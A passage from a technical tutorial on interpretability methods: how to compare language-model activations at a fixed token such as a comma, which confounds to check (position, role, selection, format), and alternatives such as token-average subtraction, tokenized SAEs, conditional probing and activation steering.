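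Matching commas on the model's next-word predictions can also remove differences that hostility caused. If hostility makes the model assign higher probability to insults, the matched commas will tend to be those where hostility had little effect. A difference that remains after matching is good evidence of something beyond the next word, but if the difference disappears, hostility may still have caused it.

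### Position and length

Hostile conversations might be shorter than friendly ones because people leave them sooner. Their commas would then come earlier on average, even after the researcher excludes the attention sinks near the start.

Patrawala and colleagues measured one way a model's processing changes as a text gets longer. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the later layer tended to reverse part of what the earlier one had added. They counted a correction whenever the two additions had a cosine similarity below −0.1. In 2,000 long Wikipedia documents, the number of corrections per token rose by about one for every further 1,000 tokens of context.

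Suppose the hostile conversations are 2,000 tokens longer than the friendly ones. Their commas would appear about 1,000 tokens later on average, and the model would make about one more correction at each, regardless of tone. This increase is modest, since the line break averages 12.4 corrections in Llama 3.1 8B and the word "sustainability" averages 7.6. But line breaks and punctuation are among the tokens with the most corrections, so the effect applies to the tokens that researchers like to compare. Patrawala and colleagues think corrections reflect how much context the model has to process. If so, the increase comes from the amount of text before the token, and not only from its position number.

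How often a word has already occurred can also affect its activations. Park and colleagues noticed that their plotted grid was wider in the middle than at the edges, which they attributed to frequency. In a walk of 1,400 tokens, a word in the middle of the grid occurs about 117 times and one in a corner about 58 times.

BERT reads sentences in pairs and adds one vector to every token of the first sentence and another to every token of the second. *What do you mean, BERT?* (Mickus, Paperno and colleagues, 2019) examined whether a word's activations differ between the two positions. It took consecutive sentences from books, two at a time, so that whether a sentence came first or second had nothing to do with its meaning, and compared the last-layer activations at the same word in first and second sentences. The activations in each group lay closer to their own group's average than to the other's,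 with an effect size of 0.527. The difference was small for punctuation and other very frequent tokens.

This test is weaker than it looks because a group's own average always gives the smallest possible mean squared distance, so the other average can never fit better, even if position has no effect. The gap that chance produces also shrinks as a word becomes more frequent, which may be why commas seemed almost unaffected by position.

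Another of their results is evidence that the effect is real. They scored the similarity of two sentences by comparing sums of BERT's activations. On one standard test, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.48 when BERT processed the sentences separately, but at only 0.36 when it processed them as a pair. Their mathematical analysis also shows that part of the added vector remains at the last layer.

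The simplest way to check for an effect of position is to compare early commas with late ones in friendly conversations alone. If that difference points in the same direction as the difference between friendly and hostile conversations, position may explain both. The researcher can then compare friendly and hostile conversations within ranges of positions, such as tokens 100 to 200 and 200 to 400. In GPT-2, the ranges have to be narrow because every position has its own vector.

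### The role of the token

The conditions may also use the same token differently, as with list commas and clause commas. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, found that even a very small model, Pythia-14M, treats such uses differently. They varied the model's weights slightly and measured how its loss on each token changed together with the behaviour of each attention head. This gave them a profile for each of 780,000 tokens in context, and the profiles contained 510 clusters. Several tokens appeared in separate clusters according to their role:

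| Token | Role in one cluster | Role in another |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Decimal point | End of a statement |
| Opening parenthesis | Before the arguments of a function | Before the letter of an answer option |
| Asterisk | Multiplication | Formatting mark |
| Double quotation mark | Opening a quotation | Closing one |

These profiles describe how the model predicts a token from the text before it, so they aren't clusters of activations. But activations seem to reflect many of the same distinctions, since Gordon and colleagues found a matching SAE feature in the larger Pythia-70M for 259 of the 510 clusters.

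In a comparison between conditions, a mixture of roles may show up as two separate groups of scores within each condition. Each group covers the same range of scores in both conditions, and only its size differs. Besides sorting the tokens by role, the researcher might combine vocabulary entries that share a role, since one cluster contained several forms of the closing quotation mark, but then the difference at layer 0 would no longer be guaranteed to be zero.

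### Where the token occurs at all

Selection effects are harder to notice than differences in role, because they can arise even if "the" has the same role everywhere. Comparing activations only at "the" limits the comparison to situations in which a writer used the word, and these may differ between honest and dishonest texts.

Suppose both kinds of text consist half of concrete events and half of general remarks. A feature has an average of 2 during concrete events and 1 during general remarks, and dishonesty has no effect on it. Honest writers use "the" for 10% of their tokens throughout. Dishonest writers also use it for 10% of tokens in general remarks, but for only 2% when they describe events, because they avoid specific things. At "the", the feature then averages 1.5 in the honest texts and

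$$\frac{0.02\times 2+0.10\times 1}{0.02+0.10}\approx 1.17$$

in the dishonest ones. The difference of 0.33 comes entirely from where the writers put "the".

A researcher can detect this from the probability the model assigned to each "the" just before it appeared. If these probabilities are typically much lower in one condition, the word is appearing in different situations. The researcher can then weight each occurrence by one divided by its probability, so that occurrences where "the" was unlikely count for more. In the example, this restores the dishonest average to 1.5. The correction works only if the probabilities are about right and "the" occurs at least sometimes in every situation. Very small probabilities also produce huge weights, so a few occurrences could determine the result.

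Adding the same ending to every text, or using an identical passage, avoids the problem because the researcher then decides where the token occurs. But other selection steps can bring it back. Jo could use only the responses in which a simple program had found where the model committed to an answer, plus one in which Jo found that point by hand. Six of the ten responses that recommended driving were usable, and they may not be typical of all ten.

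### Format and style

Two sets of prompts often differ in layout. One may contain multiple-choice questions with lettered options and the other casual requests, and the activation at a line break could easily reflect that difference.

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, has this difficulty. A test prompt usually looks like a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the two with a design that crosses purpose and format, so that evaluation and ordinary use each appear in both a benchmark format and a casual one. Invented scores for a probe illustrate what this adds:

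| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Casual format | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Format changes the score by 1.8, while purpose changes it by only 0.2 within each format. Comparing benchmark questions with casual requests combines both effects, so the difference of 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 looks like stronger evidence of evaluation awareness than it is.

The difficulty is filling all four cells with convincing texts. For the casual evaluation cell, the study used the first turn of dialogues from a test collection. An opening turn may contain no sign that it belongs to a test, so a probe that doesn't react to it could be correct.

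Style can matter even when the format is the same. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that directions built from two wordings of the same concept agreed far less than directions built from one wording on separate halves of the items. A researcher who finds the same direction in both halves of her data has therefore shown only that her wording gives a stable result. To learn about the concept, she needs several independent wordings for each condition. According to the study, the same problem affects comparisons between models, where averaging over more prompts can correct for differences between prompts but averaging over more items can't.

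### Why matching the text can't finish the job

Researchers can match the preceding words, subject, length, roles and format, but no amount of matching can establish that the remaining difference reflects an abstract state, such as the model's recognition of hostility.

In a left-to-right model with fixed weights, the activation at position $t$ is a function of the tokens up to that point and nothing else, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out:

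$$h_t=F(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

If two texts are identical up to and including a comma, the activations at the comma are identical too. If the activations differ, some earlier token must differ, and the difference in activations could be a trace of that token rather than of an abstract state. Matching the texts more closely leaves fewer tokens that could be responsible. But matching them completely also removes any difference in abstract state, because the model derives that state from the same tokens.

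*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under conditions that normally hold, different prompts produce different activations at the last token. In principle, then, the activation at one token is enough to identify every word before it. Someone could therefore work out from the activation anything a reader could judge from the text, including its hostility, even if the model had only stored the words.

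Experiments with methods that describe activations in words have run into this problem. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a language model that saw only the input text matched or outperformed these methods at extracting facts about it. The study also reconstructed the input from a single activation, and answering questions from that reconstruction matched the original method on half of one set of tasks.

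A text-only baseline is worth running alongside any comparison at commas. The researcher gives a classifier the words before each comma and asks it to identify the condition. If this classifier does as well as a probe on the activations, the probe's success is not evidence that the model has computed anything about the condition. If the probe does better, the model has at least put the information into a form that is easier to use, although a stronger text classifier might match the probe.

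The difference between a state and a trace lies in how the model organises the information and what it does with it. A single direction that responds to sarcasm, threats and cold politeness alike, without any shared vocabulary, would suggest more than stored words. So would a change in the model's replies after a researcher alters the activation along that direction. Before looking for either, she can rule out the simpler explanations:

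| Confound | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding words | The difference shrinks at commas that follow the same word, or far from telling words | Match the preceding word and sort commas by the words before them |
| Topic vocabulary | The difference survives when the earlier words are in random order | Use every subject in both conditions and test on new subjects |
| Next word | The difference grows in late layers and favours particular next words | Match the model's predictions and check the middle layers |
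| Position and length | Early and late commas differ in the same way within one condition | Compare the conditions within the same range of positions |
| Grammatical role | Both conditions contain the same groups of scores in different proportions | Sort the tokens by role |
| Selection | The model gave the token very different probabilities in the two conditions | Weight by probability, or add the same ending to every text |
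| Format and style | Different wordings of one condition give different directions | Cross format with condition and use several wordings |

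## Other ways to remove token identity

Comparing commas only with commas removes token identity completely, but it also discards most of the text, including all the content words. Several other methods keep every token and account for the current token's influence. They leave most other confounds in place, so researchers need the same further checks whichever method they use.

### Subtracting each token's average

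The closest substitute for a fixed token treats every token in the vocabulary as one. For each token $v$, the researcher averages the activations in each condition and takes the midpoint of the two averages:

$$M(v)=\frac{m_A(v)+m_B(v)}{2}$$

She then subtracts $M(v)$ from every activation at that token, averages what remains across all tokens in each condition, and compares the two averages. Their difference is exactly the second sum in Kitagawa's formula, without the composition effect. In the earlier example with two tokens, the midpoints are 2.25 for "the" and 1.25 for the comma. Subtracting them leaves an average of 0.25 at both tokens in A and −0.25 at both in B, so the difference is 0.5 even though A has four times as many instances of "the".

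A simple average over all occurrences works less well, because it lies closer to the condition where the token is more common. If "wait" occurs 95 times in A and 5 times in B, and the two sets of texts are equally long, subtracting the simple average shrinks this token's contribution to 19% of what it should be. A token that occurs in only one condition has no midpoint, so the researcher has to leave it out. The midpoints depend on the labels, so if she goes on to train a probe, she should calculate them from the training documents only.

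A regression that includes the current token as an explanatory variable can also largely remove the effect of token identity. This works well when tokens and conditions are nearly independent. In the experiment with Markov chains, Yan and colleagues report that the task and the current token shared only 2.8% of their variation. If "rude" occurs only in hostile texts, no regression can separate the effect of the word from the effect of hostility.

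Average activations for rare words are unreliable. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses a method that could help, because its estimate for each word also draws on data from similar words. It fits a linear map that predicts each activation from a static word vector, which is the same in every context, and then subtracts the prediction. This leaves the part of the activation that the static vector can't linearly predict. The paper also includes two controls. One removes random directions that account for the same share of the variation, to check whether removing any equally large share would have the same effect. The other repeats the procedure with the vectors assigned to the wrong items. Both controls would be just as useful when subtracting token averages.

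To check the result, the researcher can train a probe to identify the current token from what remains. A linear probe should do little better than guessing. An unrestricted probe is a stricter test than the token probe Rizwan and colleagues used, because the training of theirs discourages it from moving far from the arrangement of the embedding layer. A non-linear probe may still identify the token, since two tokens with the same average activation can differ in how their activations spread around it.

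Subtraction can also remove information the researcher wants. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) looks for hidden steps of a calculation at filler tokens, such as a row of dots. At each layer and position, it converts the activation into scores for the next token and subtracts each score's average over all problems. A second language model then judges the highest-ranked tokens. With ten dots in DeepSeek V3, the subtraction raised one judge's accuracy from 73.8% to 82.4%. With counting digits as filler, the subtraction lowered another judge's accuracy from 90.6% to 79.1%, because the digits were often also intermediate results.

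### A separate place for the token in a sparse autoencoder

Ordinary SAEs use many of their features to reproduce common tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in medium-sized SAEs for GPT-2 Small do this for single tokens, and almost 70% for common pairs. They suspect this happens because a common word or pair occurs far more often in the training data than any particular wider context.

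Their solution is a lookup table with one vector for each vocabulary entry. The SAE adds this vector to its reconstruction:

$$\hat h=\sum_i c_i f_i+b+T(v)$$

Here $b$ is the same for all tokens and $T(v)$ is the vector for the current token $v$. $T(v)$ starts as a scaled copy of the activation at $v$ when only the beginning-of-text marker precedes it, and training then adjusts it. Because the table already supplies the typical activation at "the", a feature for "the" would do little to improve the reconstruction.

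In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality six to ten times faster. Fewer than 5% of their features responded strongly to any single token presented without context. The table roughly doubled memory use but increased training time by only 3% to 5%. The table also helped in the larger Pythia 1.4B, though those SAEs had little training.

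Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each of several SAEs by hand, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The table raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0 in one type of SAE, but they warn that the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

The method reduces the token's influence but does not remove it. The table affects only the reconstruction. The SAE still calculates the weights $c_i$ from the full activation, so a feature can respond to a particular word. Features for short phrases also remain, such as one for "shown that" and "found that". At a fixed token, the table adds the same vector in both conditions, so the vector cancels out when they are compared. A researcher who compares commas might still prefer a tokenized SAE, because more of its features may describe the context.

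### Removing directions found in neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues cleaned their emotion vectors in a less specific way. They ran emotionally neutral transcripts through Claude and found the directions along which the activations varied most, keeping enough of them to cover 50% of the variation. They then removed these directions from each emotion vector:

$$v'=v-\sum_i (u_i\cdot v)\,u_i$$

The directions $u_i$ have length one and are at right angles to each other. If an emotion vector has a component of 3 along a single neutral direction and the rest of the vector has length 4, removing the neutral component reduces the vector's length from 5 to 4. Removing the neutral components reduced some of the fluctuation from one token to the next, but the main findings were the same without this step.

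The removed directions probably capture large differences between common tokens, along with some effects of position and format. They are less likely to capture words that are typical of emotional stories and rare in neutral text. Hollowell's replication used the same kind of clean-up, and its embedding-layer vectors still partly matched human ratings of valence.

This method therefore does not replace a fixed token, but it can be combined with one. A researcher could find the main directions in which activations at commas vary across neutral texts, then remove those directions from the difference between commas in friendly and hostile texts. She should report the result with and without this step, because neutral texts may also vary in friendliness, and the step would then remove part of what she wants to measure.

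### Probes that discount the word

To find out what context adds, researchers often train one probe on a layer's activations and another on the embeddings, then subtract the second score from the first. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out a flaw in this comparison. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so the layer would score worse than the embeddings, even though it contains exactly the information that context adds.

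Their alternative gives the embedding $e$ to both probes. The first probe also receives the activation $h$, and the second receives zeros in its place:

$$\text{gain}=\text{Perf}([e;h])-\text{Perf}([e;0])$$

They measured performance in bits. Two equally common conditions leave one bit of uncertainty. If the embedding removes 0.4 bits and the embedding and activation together remove 0.6, the gain from adding the activation is 0.2 bits.

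The correction changed what the researchers concluded about parts of speech:

| Information about parts of speech in ELMo | First contextual layer | Second contextual layer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subtraction | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Conditional probing | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits |

In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, this information had seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that what faded was mainly information already in the embeddings. For sentiment, correcting for the embeddings made almost no difference.

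The sentiment probe used averages over all the words in a sentence, and a researcher could do the same for friendly and hostile conversations. The probes were linear, so the gain also includes information that the layers only make easier to read, as in the earlier example of "screamed". Using the count of each token instead of the average embedding would avoid most of this problem, but the probe would need far more data. At a single fixed token, the embedding is always the same, so the second probe performs at chance and conditional probing becomes ordinary probing.

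*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) removes information about a word by replacing it with a mask token, and removes context by making each position attend only to itself. It then trains new probes and measures how much probe performance falls. Masking puts the same token at any position the researcher wants to study, but many left-to-right models have no mask token, and substituting an unfamiliar symbol may disrupt their processing.

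### Random labels for each word

A probe may also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. They trained the same kind of probe on the real and the random labels and called the gap in accuracy "selectivity". In ELMo's first contextual layer, the results were:

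| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural-network probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. But the random-label score also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the score dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* notes that a list of the training words and their labels would solve the random task for every word on the list.

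A probe with high selectivity, meaning that it scores much higher on real labels than on random ones, may still rely on word identity. Bondielli and colleagues used SAE features from Llama 3 8B to predict parts of speech, with 88% accuracy on real labels and 54% on random ones, and concluded that word identity plays only a minor role. But a probe on the embedding layer, which contains no context, also reached 88%. Random labels are harder to learn even from word identity, because similar words no longer share a label.

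The method can't work with one fixed token, because the random label depends only on the word and every comma therefore gets the same label. A probe that ignores the activations and always gives that label is right 100% of the time. Selectivity is the real accuracy minus that 100%, so it can never be positive, however much information the activations contain about the conditions. Using five function words hardly helps, because a probe has only five labels to memorise and can easily tell such common tokens apart. The right control here is to shuffle the condition labels among documents.

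### Holding out words

Researchers can also leave the activations as they are and test a probe on words it wasn't trained on, so that memorising words doesn't help. In the smallest version, they train the probe at "the" and test it at commas. With content words, they put some words in the training set and others in the test set.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, removed the identity of verbs. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is supposed to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. They wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, with 32 different verbs, and trained probes to identify who would act. Since the answer depends on the verb, a probe could succeed by learning which answer goes with each verb.

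On the 24 sentences of the "promised" type, a probe on the verb's activation in Qwen3-14B was always right when the researchers held out one sentence at a time, and 88.9% accurate when they held out every sentence with the same verb. In the six smaller models, the best probes scored at least 30 percentage points lower on these sentences in the second test, although three of them had scored above 90% in the first. Those probes had apparently learned mostly about particular verbs.

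This test is weaker if the held-out verb resembles one in the training set. The German "versprach" means "promised", and a multilingual model may represent the two similarly. Success with a new verb could therefore come partly from the verb's meaning rather than the sentence's structure. Splitting hostile conversations so that "furious" and "angry" fall in different sets would have the same problem.

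Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used words with no such connection, arranged in abstract patterns. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both have the pattern ABBA. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. The researchers trained a probe to recognise the pattern with one vocabulary, tested it on another with no words in common, and then swapped the vocabularies. They used a separate probe to identify the last word.

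In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the pattern became easier to recognise across vocabularies while the word became harder to identify. Both probes used only what each layer added to the residual stream, so the result doesn't show that the middle layers erase the word. It may still have been easy to identify from the full activation.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What can still mislead | Main cost | When to use it |
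|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed token | Effects specific to that token | Ignores most of the text | For a property of the whole text |
| Subtracting token averages | Different uses of the same word | Needs each token in both conditions | Instead of a fixed token, if content words matter |
| Tokenized SAE | Features for words and short phrases | Training a new SAE | With a fixed token, to search for unknown features |
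| Removing neutral directions | Words that are rare in neutral text | May remove part of the property | With a fixed token, to reduce noise |
| Conditional probing | Information that layers only make easier to read | More data and a second probe | Instead of a fixed token, to measure what context adds |
| Random labels per word | Real links between words and conditions | An extra probe | With probes trained on many different words |
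| Holding out words | Similar words in training and test | Less training data | With any probe that covers several words |

A fixed token is a sensible starting point for comparing two sets of ordinary texts because it requires no model of what the token contributes to the activations. Subtracting each token's average activation can then show whether content words differ between the sets in the same direction as the fixed token. If they don't, the effect of the condition probably depends on the kind of word.

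### Changing the activation at the fixed token

Even if all these methods agree, they show only that the activations differ. To find out whether the model uses the difference, the researcher has to change the activations and check whether the output changes. She could take the average difference between activations at commas in hostile and friendly conversations, add it at the commas of a friendly conversation, and check whether the reply becomes more hostile. She could also remove the direction of that difference from the activations at commas in hostile conversations, as in the earlier work on film reviews.

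Either change needs a control, because any large disturbance can affect the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removes the directions that a probe relies on and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. As with subtraction, it is better if the control also removes the same amount of variation.

Lu and colleagues show why a probe's success is not enough to establish that the model uses the direction the probe found. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, they pushed the activations along that direction, towards the right answer. None of the 18 wrong answers to "promised" sentences changed, at any strength. Replacing whole activations with those from another sentence did fix some wrong answers, and worked best ten layers after the probe's best layer. Replacements from correct examples fixed wrong answers more often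 than those from incorrect ones, by 37 percentage points. The model evidently used information about who would act, but apparently not along the probe's direction. The two tests aren't directly comparable, though, because the push was at the probe's best layer and the most effective replacement was ten layers later.

Sofroniew and colleagues had more success with their emotion vectors. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of this effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted Claude's preferences beforehand.

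This is good evidence that the model uses these directions. Claude answered with "A" or "B", so the vectors can't have worked simply by making emotional words more likely in the answer. But the experiment doesn't establish that the second vector represents hostility in particular. A vector for anything unpleasant might lower an activity's score just as much.

At commas, too, an added difference that makes replies more hostile could represent hostility, a quarrelsome topic or a style of writing that often leads to insults. The researcher can test whether adding it changes only what hostility should affect. If a reply about cooking becomes hostile but stays on the subject, that is better evidence that the difference represents hostility than if the reply turns to politics. If adding the difference has no effect, the model may still be using copies of the information at other tokens.
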